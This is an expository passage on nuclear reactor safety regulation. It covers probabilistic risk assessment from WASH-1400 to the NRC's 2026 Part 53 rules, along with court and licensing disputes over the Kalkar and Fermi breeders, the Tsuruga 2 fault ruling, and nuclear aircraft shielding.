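Including earthquakes in the calculation raises the estimated frequency of a large release about 10,000-fold, although no single part becomes noticeably less reliable. An analyst who tested every pump and pipe thoroughly but left out earthquakes would underestimate the frequency by that factor.

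Fault trees came from the aerospace industry, where engineers had used them on the Minuteman missile. NASA adopted them in the 1960s but found the uncertainties in its numbers too large. Critics of nuclear power noticed that NASA was moving away from fault trees at about the time the nuclear industry adopted them.

### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1970 Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked the AEC for the unpublished update of WASH-740. The AEC refused to release it but promised a new study. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead it. Hanauer himself had doubted that analysts had adequate data on failure rates or could be sure they had considered every way a reactor could fail. Rasmussen warned him that the results might be quite inaccurate, and Hanauer answered that they might have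 to learn by trying.

WASH-1400 was the first full probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of nuclear plants. More than 50 contractors and AEC employees worked on it for over three years, and the NRC published the final report in October 1975. The team examined only two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and used them to represent the American industry.

The report put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, or one in 200 years for 100 reactors. Bartel writes that this was more frequent than people had previously expected, but that most accidents would do less harm than many had feared. The report also found that small leaks contributed more to the risk than the sudden break of the largest pipe, which had dominated the argument over emergency cooling, and that a complete loss of electric power was important too.

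The AEC presented these results as reassurance. Dixy Lee Ray, the AEC's chairman, told Congress in 1974 that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind in poker twice. The report's executive summary compared reactors with earthquakes, hurricanes and airplane crashes. Such comparisons are misleading because Rasmussen's team could not calculate the odds of a large release of radioactive material exactly, as anyone can for a poker hand, and had no long record of such releases, as insurers and airlines have for crashes.

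In 1977 Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee that oversaw the NRC, complained that the report gave a misleading impression of certainty. The NRC appointed seven reviewers under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. In September 1978 they praised the method and recommended that regulators use it, but concluded that the executive summary overstated the study's findings and that the study itself understated its uncertainties. They doubted its weather model and thought its evacuation plans too optimistic. They also found that it had not dealt properly with earthquakes, fires and human error, and that it covered only accidents at full power. Lewis told the commissioners that, given the uncertainties, he could not use the study to say anything useful about how safe civilian reactors were.

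In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the report's executive summary and warned against uncritical use of absolute risk values, but it still considered the report a source of important insights. Newspapers reported the decision more bluntly, and the *New York Times* wrote in its headline that the agency had revoked its support for the study.

On March 28, two months later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island. Pumps in the secondary cooling system failed, and an unauthorized maintenance procedure kept the backup pumps from helping. A relief valve opened as it should have, then stuck open and let cooling water escape, while the control panel indicated that it was closed. The operators misread the situation and shut down pumps that the core needed.

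Both sides could find support in the accident. It began with a small leak, which WASH-1400 had moved to the top of its ranking of accidents, and the containment held, as the study had predicted for such a melt. But the study had not identified this sequence, in which misled operators turned off working equipment, and had not examined a reactor from the same manufacturer. A single accident cannot confirm or refute a frequency of one in 20,000, but this one was better evidence for the study's ranking and for Lewis's complaint about human error.

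### Reactors that fail to shut down

In another dispute, regulators set a reliability target that nobody could demonstrate. Ordinary disturbances, such as the loss of a pump or a turbine, require a reactor to shut down quickly. If the control rods do not go in, the reactor keeps producing far more heat than its emergency systems can remove. Engineers call this an anticipated transient without scram.

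In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory staff set a target that failed emergency shutdowns should cause serious harm no more than once in 10 million reactor-years. If a plant needs one emergency shutdown a year and any failed shutdown would cause serious harm, its shutdown system may fail no more than once in 10 million attempts. Confirming this at 95 percent confidence would take about 30 million shutdowns without a failure. A hundred reactors that each shut down ten times a year would take about 30,000 years to reach that number.

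Manufacturers calculated that their systems were already reliable enough, because several independent parts would have to fail at once. The staff doubted that the parts were independent. Identical parts that come from one factory and receive the same maintenance can fail for the same reason, and no one could rule this out by calculation.

Two incidents strengthened the staff's case. In June 1980 about 40 percent of the control rods at the third reactor at Browns Ferry, in Alabama, failed to go in fully when operators shut it down. In February 1983 the automatic shutdown system at Salem, in New Jersey, failed twice in four days because two circuit breakers meant to back each other up both stuck. The operators shut the reactor down by hand each time.

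In June 1984 the NRC settled the matter with a rule that required equipment instead of a proven failure rate. Pressurized-water reactors, which keep their cooling water from boiling, needed a separate system to start the backup water supply and stop the turbine. Reactors of this type from two of the three manufacturers also needed a second, different shutdown system. Boiling-water reactors needed another way to insert the control rods, pumps that could inject a neutron-absorbing solution, and an automatic cutoff for the pumps that circulate water through the core.

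This replaced a required result with a list of required hardware. An inspector can check in an afternoon whether a plant has a second shutdown system. The industry had to install equipment it had called unnecessary, and the new systems almost certainly made plants safer. But nobody has shown that any plant meets the original target, and the rule no longer requires anyone to show it.

### Safety goals and permitted increases in risk

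On August 4, 1986, the NRC adopted a policy on how safe reactors should be. In its own later description, the NRC started from the principle that nuclear power should not add significantly to the other risks that society bears. The policy turned this into two numerical health objectives:

- For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of death from all other accidents. Americans then had about a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the limit is about 5 in 10 million per year.
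- For people living within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. That risk was about 2 in 1,000 per year, so the limit is about 2 in a million per year.

In practice the staff used two substitutes that were easier to calculate: no more than one core melt in 10,000 reactor-years, and no more than one large early release in 100,000. Meeting the second limit satisfies the first objective only if an average person within a mile has less than a 1 in 20 chance (5 × 10⁻⁷ ÷ 10⁻⁵) of dying promptly when a large early release occurs. The objectives were goals for the NRC's own policy, and a plant that missed them did not automatically lose its license.

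Between 1981 and 1984 the nuclear industry ran a research program that found severe accidents to be extremely improbable, and their risks to be well below even the interim version of the NRC's goals. Bartel notes that the industry presented these conclusions to try to prevent new rules on severe accidents. The people who make the choices in a risk assessment often have an interest in its result, although this does not make the industry's conclusions wrong.

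In 1995 the NRC announced that it would use PRA in all regulatory matters, as far as methods and data allowed, to complement its deterministic rules. Three years later it published Regulatory Guide 1.174, which explained how owners could use PRA to justify changes to their licenses, such as testing a pump less often. The NRC would generally consider a change that added less than one core melt in a million reactor-years. It would consider an increase between one in a million and one in 100,000 only if the plant's total was below about one in 10,000, and it would not normally consider larger increases. The limits for large early releases were ten times stricter. The owner also had to preserve safety margins and defense in depth, the use of several layers of protection.

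The guide openly permitted small increases in risk, which the older rules had no way to express. It let owners relax individual expensive requirements that protected nobody. Small errors matter more for this purpose than for ranking accidents, since a PRA that misses a common cause of failure may show a substantial increase in risk as a tiny one. The requirement for defense in depth gives some protection against that mistake.

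### Part 53

The NRC's licensing rules, Parts 50 and 52, were written for large water-cooled plants, and developers of other designs had to request exemptions from requirements that did not fit. In 2019 Congress told the agency to write rules that would suit any technology. The new rules, Part 53, took effect on April 29, 2026. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), applicants can still choose the old rules instead of Part 53. Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) quotes an NRC official who expected the agency to approve designs in 18 months or less.

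Part 53 gives risk analysis a much larger role. The official online text, eCFR's *Design and Analysis Requirements*, requires an applicant to perform a probabilistic risk assessment, another systematic evaluation of risk, or a combination of the two. The applicant must use this analysis to help choose which accidents the design must handle and to decide which equipment matters for safety. The analysis must cover human errors, external hazards and every operating state in which the plant could release radioactive material. The owner must update it at least every five years. These provisions address several of Lewis's criticisms of WASH-1400.

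The proposed version had relied on PRA alone. *Part 53*, by the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favors nuclear power, supports the alternatives because some new technologies lack the data or operating history for a full PRA. That is a reasonable argument for flexibility, but a developer with too little data for a PRA also has too little to be confident of a very low accident rate by any other method.

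The final rule contains no numerical limit on overall risk. An earlier draft would have made the numbers in the 1986 health objectives binding. In comments on that draft published by the NRC, one commenter struck out the paragraph because it "inappropriately" turned the numbers into regulation, and the commissioners rejected it in March 2024. Under eCFR's *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents*, applicants must instead use "comprehensive risk metrics" that meet objectives "acceptable" to the NRC and provide "an appropriate level of safety". Applicants propose both the metrics and the objectives, and the NRC decides whether to accept them.

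The NRC said that the 1986 objectives remain one acceptable choice, and that no single requirement determines whether a plant is "safe enough". It also had a technical reason to allow flexibility, because "core melt" means little in a reactor whose fuel is already liquid. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) likewise treats risk measures like these as one part of finding a plant adequately safe, alongside other limits.

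Critics on opposite sides dislike the result. The Union of Concerned Scientists told the NRC that the requirement was subjective and would make it harder to ensure that new reactors are as safe as existing ones. The Breakthrough Institute complains that the rule doesn't clearly define "safe enough", and expects most developers to fall back on the established benchmarks. If they do, those benchmarks will work much like a binding limit, except that a developer whose design misses them can now propose a different measure.

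Some deterministic requirements remain. Applicants must still analyze a set of design-basis accidents deterministically, relying only on equipment that meets the strictest quality standards. The dose criterion is still 25 rem, the figure from 1962. Commenters wanted 5 or 10 rem, but the NRC replied that 25 rem is a tool for choosing safety features, not an acceptable dose to the public. For other accidents, applicants may not rely solely on one engineered feature or human action.

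The NRC left out the general design criteria, a list of features that Part 50 requires. It also dropped a proposed requirement that plants limit the radioactive release if a large airliner hit them. When it introduced a similar rule in 2009, it had estimated the costs but not the benefits, apart from "improvement in knowledge". In 2026 it argued that airport security and hardened cockpits had made attacks like those of September 11, 2001 much less likely, so the benefit might no longer justify the cost. The argument may well be right, but the agency made it without calculating a frequency, much as earlier engineers had done when they called an accident incredible.

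Under Part 53, an applicant may also justify a site in a more populated area by weighing the risks to society against the benefits, although the rule keeps a preference for sparsely populated sites. Under this rule, Consolidated Edison could have made such a case for Queens, but it would still have had to show that the plant was safe there.

### Executive Order 14300 and later rules

On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale and speed up licensing. The order did not create Part 53, and the commissioners had rejected the binding health numbers more than a year earlier, but it had narrower effects on the final text. It told the NRC to reconsider the principle of "as low as reasonably achievable", which had required owners to keep doses below the legal limit where they reasonably could. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear*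 (2026) points out that Part 53 no longer uses the phrase. Part 53 also lets some license renewals go ahead without a review by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards.

In October 2026 the NRC finalized amendments to Parts 50 and 53 that let developers of commercial reactors draw on authorizations that the Department of Energy or the Department of War gave to demonstration reactors of the same design. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) calls this the first major change to reactor regulations under the order. Test results from a real reactor are better evidence than a calculation, but a few years of them reveal little about very rare accidents.

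A month later the agency announced a rule that limits the advisory committee to safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies, as Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports. This could save time on repeated designs. But the committee raised doubts about containment in 1966 while reviewing reactors that differed from earlier ones mainly in size. Whether it could raise such doubts again depends on how broadly the NRC interprets "safety-significant".

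The NRC proposed larger changes in 2026. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page revision of reactor licensing from that summer, and Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* covers a further proposal on licensing and oversight. In another, the NRC reconsiders the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that even the smallest dose of radiation adds a proportional risk of harm. Dropping that assumption would lower the calculated cancer risk of many accidents without any change to the plants.

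### Predictions and experience

The sociologist John Downer and the physicist M. V. Ramana deny that anyone can know these accident rates. In *Empires built on sand* (2020), they argue that people trust reactor assessments because they trust engineering in general. Daily use has shown bridges and telephones to be reliable, but reactors are too few and too varied to be tested that way. Trust in reactor assessments has legal consequences. After Vermont tried to close an aging reactor on safety grounds, a federal appeals court ruled in 2013 that the state could not overrule the NRC's safety judgment.

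They also object that regulators stop considering an accident if its probability is low enough. American authorities plan evacuations and stockpile medicine for small leaks, they write, but not for a disaster on the scale of Fukushima, the Japanese plant where three cores melted after a tsunami in 2011. In their view, regulators still treat such disasters as "hypothetical". If so, regulators have returned to dividing accidents into credible and incredible ones, now by a calculated probability instead of an unstated one. Farmer wanted large, rare releases to be considered, and his graph included them. Part 53 goes some way toward his approach by requiring applicants to analyze "very unlikely" sequences, but it does not by itself require anyone to prepare a city for such an accident.

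Downer and Ramana add that catastrophic accidents have been orders of magnitude more frequent than official assessments predicted. Whether this is true depends on which reactors and which predictions one compares. The world's power reactors have run for a little more than 20,000 reactor-years. At WASH-1400's rate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, there should have been about one. There have been three major accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in the Soviet Union in 1986, and Fukushima. If the predicted rate were right and accidents were independent, the chance of three or more would be about 8 percent.

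Counting damaged reactors instead gives five core melts, or one in about 4,000 reactor-years. The chance of five or more would be only about 0.4 percent, but that calculation assumes the melts were independent, and a single tsunami caused three of them. Counting partial melts at small or experimental plants, such as Fermi in 1966, would raise the rate further.

The American record looks better. Commercial reactors in the United States have run for about 5,000 reactor-years with one core melt in a large water-cooled plant. WASH-1400 predicts 0.25 core melts over that period, with about a 22 percent chance of at least one. This is the fairest test of the study because it covered only American water-cooled reactors, but one accident is very little data.

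The worldwide record is therefore three to five times worse than WASH-1400's estimate, a serious discrepancy but not one of several orders of magnitude. The gap is larger between the record and claims for newer designs. Downer and Ramana cite the French manufacturer Areva, which estimated that its EPR reactor would suffer core damage once in 1.6 million years. The record does not refute Areva's figure, because most of the reactors in it were never supposed to be that safe. The figure is also unconfirmed, because the few EPRs in service have run for only a few decades combined.

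Defenders of the estimates can correctly reply that Chernobyl had a different design and that Rasmussen's team did not properly analyze external floods. But if analysts exclude each accident because its cause was outside the calculation, no accident can count against the calculation. People who live near a plant are exposed to the causes the analysts left out as well as those they included.

The best argument for PRA is that it made analysts trace the consequences of each small failure, which revealed dangers that a list of dramatic accidents had hidden. This benefit does not depend on the estimate of total risk. Saul Levine, who had helped lead the Reactor Safety Study, compared its results with the regulations of 1975 and found some rules too strict and others inadequate. Robert Budnitz, who served on the Lewis panel and later ran the NRC's research office, said 40 years afterward that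 the study had missed no important accident sequences and that its frequencies were "more or less right". He was hardly a neutral judge, and his first claim holds only for broad types of accident, since the study missed the operators' actions at Three Mile Island. An NRC study of five plants in 1990, with 15 more years of data, reached similar results and found the plants somewhat safer.

The complete loss of electric power best shows both the value and the limits of the method. Rasmussen's team identified it in 1975 as an important danger that the deterministic rules did not adequately address, but the NRC did not issue a rule on it until 1988. At Fukushima, emergency power survived the earthquake but failed when the tsunami arrived, and three cores melted much as analysts would have predicted for a blackout. Analysts had known for decades what a blackout could do to a reactor, but they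 had a much poorer idea of how often flooding from the sea would cause one.

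## Reactors stopped because their safety could not be proved

Nobody can confirm a reactor's accident rate by watching it run, so someone has to decide how much doubt is acceptable before it may start. In disputes over fast breeder reactors, courts in the United States and West Germany both accepted less than certainty. The American reactor went into operation, but the German one, at Kalkar on the lower Rhine, was ready by 1985 and never ran. In Japan, the nuclear regulator refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because its owner could not rule out an active fault underneath it.

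### How a breeder core can release energy suddenly

More than 99 percent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which ordinary reactors mostly cannot split. But when a uranium-238 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it soon turns into plutonium, which they can split. A breeder reactor is designed to make more plutonium than it consumes. This takes many spare neutrons, and plutonium yields more of them when it absorbs fast neutrons. Fast breeders therefore use liquid sodium as a coolant instead of water, which would slow the neutrons down. In a brochure archived by the Laka Foundation, the consortium behind the Kalkar design promoted breeders as a way to make fuel from depleted uranium, which water-cooled reactors cannot use.

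In an ordinary reactor, the chain reaction depends on the water between the fuel rods, so it usually weakens if the water escapes or the rods melt together. The fuel in a fast breeder is more concentrated and can sustain the reaction without water. If the fuel melts and slumps together, fewer neutrons escape from the core and the reaction speeds up. In a breeder of Kalkar's size, losing sodium from the core can also speed it up.

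Control rods can normally keep up with such changes because a small share of the neutrons, well under 1 percent, appear only seconds after a nucleus splits. A reactor in normal operation needs these delayed neutrons to sustain the chain reaction. If the fuel packs together so tightly that the reaction can grow without them, no control rod can move fast enough. Suppose, for illustration, that each generation of neutrons lasts half a millionth of a second and is 0.1 percent larger than the one before. There are 2,000 generations in a thousandth of a second, so in that time the power grows by a factor of

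1.001²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 7.4

After ten thousandths of a second, it would be nearly 500 million times higher. But the fuel would vaporize and blow itself apart first, ending the reaction. Heat also makes uranium-238 absorb more neutrons, which slows the rise. Designers needed to know how hard the burst would hit the reactor vessel.

The physicists Hans Bethe and J. A. Tait analyzed such a burst in 1956, and engineers named the accident after them. Marth's insider history of the Kalkar project, *Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte* (1992), calls protection against this accident the reviewers' most drastic technical demand. The reactor tank had to withstand 150 megajoules of mechanical energy, and the primary cooling system 370 megajoules, about the energy released by 88 kilograms of TNT. If both the inner and outer tanks failed, a structure below them had to catch the molten core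 and cool it indefinitely. Marth considered these demands clearly stricter than international practice at the time.

### The Kalkar decision

The authorities granted the first construction permit on December 18, 1972. Josef Maas, who owned a farm within a mile of the site, sued to have the permit revoked. Section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act required applicants to take every necessary precaution against damage "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". In 1977 an appeals court in Münster halted the case because it doubted that such a general law could cover breeders. According to an abstract of its ruling, *Constitutionality of section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act* (1978), the court thought licensing breeders under section 7 violated the separation of powers, parliamentary democracy and the rule of law. It wanted parliament to decide on breeders explicitly.

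On August 8, 1978, the judges unanimously upheld section 7 in the Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978). Parliament had already chosen nuclear power, they held, and could leave the technical details to the executive. Maas's side had also argued that the law protected life and health too weakly. The Federal Constitutional Court answered with an argument that applies well beyond reactors:

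1. The state has a duty to protect people's basic rights, including life and health, from technologies that it licenses.
2. Human knowledge is limited, so nobody can exclude every possible danger from a technical plant with absolute certainty.
3. If the constitution demanded such certainty, the state could license almost no technology.
4. The state must therefore rely on estimates guided by "practical reason".
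5. Uncertainty beyond the threshold of practical reason is inescapable, and all citizens must bear it as a burden of living in society.

The risk beyond that threshold is the residual risk, which the court limited. The law does not allow residual damage, meaning harm that the authorities expect and accept, but it does allow a license when they cannot completely rule out future harm. The probability of an accident must be as low as possible, and the more serious its consequences would be, the lower the probability must be. The authorities must also provide "the best possible protection" that current science allows.

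The reference to science made the standard unusually strict. The judges compared it with two alternatives. If a law refers to "generally recognized technical rules", an agency need only find out what most practitioners accept, but such rules lag behind new technology. A "state of the art" standard does not have to wait for general acceptance. Section 7 went further and required the agency to follow scientific knowledge itself, so what counted as sufficient protection could change while a plant was under construction.

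The argument works against anyone who demands certainty from one technology but not from others. But it does not show that the people of Kalkar had to accept this reactor, because a country can ban breeders and still license dams and trains. The judges left that choice to parliament and the government, and said that parliament would have to act again if the feared dangers became more probable. They also did not give a number for the risk that practical reason allows, whereas the American safety goals of 1986 included numerical targets. A ministry and its critics could therefore both appeal to practical reason and disagree by a factor of 1,000 about how low the risk had to be.

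The claim that all citizens bear the residual risk is also questionable, since a farmer within a mile of the reactor bears far more of it than someone in Munich. Everyone may live near some hazard, but that answers the objection only if the burdens roughly even out.

In April 1984, an administrative court in Düsseldorf applied the decision to the Bethe-Tait accident in rejecting Maas's suits against the permits issued up to 1982. Maas's side objected that the calculations relied in places on estimated probabilities. The court answered that demanding a complete physical description, without any uncertain assumptions, would ignore the limits of human knowledge.

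### Reasonable assurance for the Fermi reactor

In 1961 the US Supreme Court had ruled on a narrower question about the Fermi breeder reactor in Michigan. The AEC had let a company build the reactor on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from the center of Detroit and 30 from the center of Toledo, but not yet operate it. Under the permit terms reproduced on FindLaw, the company had to show "reasonable assurance" of public safety in a final report on hazards before getting an operating license. Labor unions sued to stop construction.

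The appeals court for the D.C. Circuit sided with the unions in *International Union of E., R. & M. Wkrs. v. United States*, ruling that the AEC had to find that the reactor would be safe before anyone built it. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed this ruling in *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians*. It held that the AEC could permit construction if it had reasonable assurance that a reactor of this general type could run at the site without undue risk. The AEC would have to make a positive finding that the public had "adequate protection" only before operation.

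Adequate protection is a standard for how safe the reactor must be, and reasonable assurance for how sure the AEC must be of that safety. The German court's "practical reason" covers both. But the American justices were interpreting a statute on when the AEC had to make its finding, and did not rule on whether the constitution obliges citizens to bear a risk.

The ruling in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* let a company begin building before it had the evidence to justify operating. This is sensible for a prototype, because some evidence comes only from detailed design and testing. Douglas, joined by Justice Hugo Black, dissented. He pointed out that the act's section on construction permits contained no separate safety standard, and that a company would get its operating license if it built the plant as approved, unless someone showed good cause against it. He expected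 that once a company had invested millions, momentum would favor the company over the public.

The Fermi reactor did get its operating license. When part of its core melted in 1966, the public remained safe, as the AEC had said it would, but the designers had been too confident in the reactor.

### How the finished plant at Kalkar died

Governments and companies spent billions on the Kalkar reactor, most of it public money, but this was not enough to save the project. In December 1978 the West German parliament voted to continue construction but required a second parliamentary vote before the reactor could start. It also appointed a commission, which ordered two studies. The first came from the Karlsruhe research center, where the German breeder program had begun. Its researchers calculated that even under pessimistic assumptions a burst would release less than 100 megajoules of mechanical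 energy, and they considered more than 370 megajoules practically impossible. Bethe wrote to the commission in March 1982 that the 1956 paper had been "far too conservative" and that he had great confidence in the Karlsruhe group's conclusions.

For the second study, on risk, the commission also paid critics of the breeder to do a parallel analysis. The official team took the probability of exceeding 370 megajoules from a survey of 15 experts and institutions. This was reasonable without data, but it measured opinion. The critics assumed that the containment would fail immediately and gave no probabilities. Marth calls their assumptions extreme and partly arbitrary, but he worked for the Karlsruhe center and was not neutral. The commission voted 11 to 5 in September 1982 to let the reactor start, and parliament agreed in December.

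By then the expected cost had risen from about 1.5 billion marks in 1972 to more than 6 billion, and completion had slipped by seven and a half years. Consultants hired by the government in 1981 attributed two to three years of the delay to allowing for the Bethe-Tait accident in the building, and another three to four years to allowing for it in the cooling systems. They saw a tendency to pursue absolute safety regardless of cost. In effect, the reviewers were asking for something close to certainty, although the constitutional court had said the law did not require certainty.

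The state of North Rhine-Westphalia issued the permits on behalf of the federal government. Its governing party, the Social Democrats, had supported the project for years but turned against it after losing power federally in 1982. Friedhelm Farthmann, who had approved about a dozen of the plant's permits as a state minister, said in 1985 that the state would fight in court, if necessary, until the breeder died a gentle death. But in October of that year the state granted another partial permit. Like every partial permit, it required a provisional finding that the plant as a whole could be safe, and the state made that finding.

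No further permit followed. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and that summer Reimut Jochimsen, the minister now in charge, announced at a press conference that he could no longer make the provisional finding. He cited similarities to Chernobyl, unreliable calculations of the Bethe-Tait accident, and faults found during testing. In 1987 he said he intended to refuse permission to load the fuel. The state never issued the operating license, which the owners had applied for in 1984.

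The minister's technical reasons had some basis. About 200 kilograms of sodium had caught fire on the roof of the reactor building in 1984, and in 1985 workers found cracked welds in sodium drain tanks. Two critics, Donderer and Tränkle, had also used an American computer program to calculate much larger bursts than the permits assumed. But the owners had the welds redone and changed the sodium system. Karlsruhe researchers attributed the larger bursts to numerical errors, and the critics never published their work for other specialists to check.

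In 1987 the federal Reactor Safety Commission discussed the accident with experts from France, Britain, Japan and the United States, who said their countries counted it as part of the residual risk. The commission's reviewers concluded that a burst would stay far below 370 megajoules. They also listed basic differences between Kalkar and Chernobyl. The head of TÜV Rheinland, the plant's main inspection body, had written in 1986 that there was no safety reason to keep the plant from operating and that the decision was now political.

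In April 1988 the federal environment minister ordered the state to accept the commission's view of Chernobyl and stop requesting expert reports on it. The state sued, and the constitutional court ruled against it on every point in May 1990. The state still did not issue the license, because it could keep asking new questions about other matters. Keeping the plant ready, with its sodium hot and circulating, cost 105 million marks a year. On March 20, 1991, the research ministry, three power companies and Siemens agreed to stop paying, and the ministry announced the end of the project the next day.

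Marth attributes the project's end to politics, and the evidence mostly supports him. The state reversed its judgment of the plant within nine months, against the advice of its main reviewers, although the design had hardly changed. When its longtime reviewer of the Bethe-Tait accident reached a favorable conclusion in 1986, the state gave the work to a firm with little experience in the subject. Quimbee's *The Kalkar II Nuclear Power Plant Case* also describes the plant as meeting every licensing requirement until the state changed its position after Chernobyl.

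Chernobyl's effect is harder to isolate. On April 28, 1986, before they had heard of the accident, the Social Democrats' energy advisers resolved to outlaw the use of plutonium, which would have ended the Kalkar project. But the state had granted a permit six months earlier, and it stopped granting them only after Chernobyl. The accident probably turned a policy of delay and litigation into an open refusal. Opposition to nuclear power had also come to be about more than the risk of accidents. In *Akzeptanz*, Renn describes nuclear power as a symbol in a broader conflict over science, technology, values and ways of life.

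Cost was the immediate reason for ending the project in 1991, but 105 million marks a year was little compared with the 6.5 billion budgeted for construction. The sponsors would probably have kept paying if they had had a starting date. The project was also easier to give up because its economic case had weakened. To save on fuel costs, the owners had chosen a core that would make slightly less plutonium than it burned, so the reactor would not have worked as a breeder.

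The safety requirement harmed the Kalkar project mainly by delaying it. Nearly every official reviewer thought the design met the requirement, but it did so too late. The consultants attributed five to seven years of the delay to the Bethe-Tait accident. Without those years, the plant could have been ready in the early 1980s, when the Social Democrats still supported it. France and Britain built breeders of similar size between 1968 and 1974, and both went into operation.

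### The fault under Tsuruga 2

Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority, set up in 2012 after the Fukushima disaster, introduced standards in 2013 that prohibit reactor buildings and other important structures above an active fault. The regulator treats a fault as active unless the evidence rules out movement in roughly the last 120,000 to 130,000 years. An owner cannot bring a reactor that fails this rule into compliance, because the building cannot be moved.

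World Nuclear News' *Tsuruga 2 non-compliant with safety standards, regulator rules* (2024) reports that expert panels concluded in May 2013 and again in March 2015 that an active fault lay under the second reactor at Tsuruga, on the Sea of Japan. The owner, Japan Atomic Power Company, disagreed and in November 2015 applied to restart the reactor. Problems with the company's documents led to a two-year suspension of the review, according to S&P Global (2024). A Japan Today headline in the University of Chicago's *Featured Topics*, a collection of nuclear news, refers to these problems as "data tampering".

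The dispute was about the K fault, which lies about 300 meters north of the reactor building. Nuclear Engineering International's *Japan's nuclear regulator rejects Tsuruga NPP restart over seismic safety concerns* reports that the regulator could not rule out that this active fault connects to one under the reactor. The review team reached this conclusion on July 26, 2024, and the regulator formally refused the application on November 13. AP describes the refusal as the first under the 2013 standards.

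At Tsuruga, the company had to prove that a fault had not moved, which is much harder than proving that a structure is strong enough. A single displaced layer of the right age would prove that the fault had moved, but an undisturbed layer proves only that it did not move at that spot, and only if geologists can date the layer. They also cannot dig up all the ground beneath a reactor building. Engineers at Kalkar had a similar problem. They could test steel samples to see how much pressure the reactor tank would absorb, but they struggled mainly to show that no larger burst could occur.

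Suppose, for illustration, that a connection between the faults is initially as likely as not, and that a survey would detect a real connection four times out of five. After one survey that finds nothing, the probability of a connection is

(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17 percent

A second independent survey lowers the probability to about 4 percent and a third to less than 1 percent, but no number of surveys lowers it to zero. If every survey misses the same ground under the building, the later ones barely lower it. The rule sets no percentage at which the regulator must be satisfied.

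The company maintained that its own analysis showed the fault was inactive and did not extend under the reactor. The rule itself can also be disputed, because a fault that moves once in 100,000 years has about a 0.03 percent chance of moving during 30 years of operation. An American regulator comparing risks by frequency might accept that chance, depending on what the movement would do to the plant.

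The regulator had good reasons not to make that comparison. Engineers can design a building for strong shaking, but ground that shifts beneath it could break the structure, the pipes and the backup cooling at the same time. Nobody can estimate how often a fault moves without agreement on whether it has moved at all. After Fukushima, where the tsunami exceeded what the owner had planned for, it also made sense to require the company that wanted to run the reactor to prove it was safe. That company had supplied unreliable records, which weakened its claim to the benefit of the doubt.

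Some sites can meet the standard. At the Shika plant, on the same coast, the regulator accepted in 2023 that faults under the second reactor were inactive, although an earlier panel had suspected they were active. The regulator relied partly on minerals that had grown across the faults and remained undisturbed. Tsuruga 2 may have failed because of its geology or because the company gathered poor evidence, and the refusal does not show which.

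The company's president, Mamoru Muramatsu, said in July 2024 that the company would carry out any additional surveys needed, according to Japan Energy Hub's *Nuclear Regulation Authority indicates Tsuruga Unit 2 will be denied approval* (2024). The regulator refused the application without waiting for them. Kamisawa, writing for a group critical of nuclear power, concluded in *Denial of Approval to Restart due to Active Fault* that the company's reactor had no prospect of operating.

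Tsuruga 2 is a much clearer case than Kalkar of a safety requirement stopping a reactor. The rule was in force, and the company could not show that it complied. It had sought a restart for nine years, while the government was trying to bring more reactors back into service. Once the regulator decided that it could not exclude an active fault, it had to refuse the restart under the rule. At Kalkar, German law required a judgment about acceptable risk, and a minister who opposed the plant could decline to make that judgment in its favor.

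## Nuclear-powered aircraft, missiles and spacecraft

Between 1946 and 1965, the United States spent about $1.3 billion trying to fly with nuclear energy. None of the three main programs, Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion, Project Pluto and Project Orion, ever flew anything on nuclear power. Unlike the reactors at Kalkar and Tsuruga, a flying reactor cannot keep a fixed distance from people, and a containment strong enough to survive a crash would probably be too heavy to lift. Radiation made all three programs harder to carry out, but other reasons for stopping them were at least as strong.

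### The nuclear airplane

An airplane that burns jet fuel has to land or refuel within hours, while one with a reactor could in principle stay up for days. The Air Force wanted a bomber that could take off from deep inside the United States, reach any target in the world by a roundabout route and return. GAO, the auditing office of Congress, put the cost of the program at $1.04 billion from 1946 to 1961. The Air Force and the AEC each paid about half, and the Navy added $14 million.

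The crew had to share the aircraft with a running reactor, which gives off neutrons and gamma rays. Each inch of shielding stops a roughly constant fraction of the radiation that reaches it, so each tenfold cut in the dose takes about the same extra thickness. But each new layer goes outside the last one, so it covers a larger area and weighs more.

Suppose a reactor is a sphere five feet across and two inches of lead cut the gamma rays tenfold. The first two-inch layer weighs about 10,000 pounds and the fifth almost 16,000. The five layers together weigh about 64,000 pounds and cut the dose by a factor of 100,000. If the crew accepted ten times the dose, the designers could leave off the fifth layer. Neutrons need additional shielding made of lighter materials. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pluto* (1964) puts the total shielding for the actual airplane at more than 100,000 pounds.

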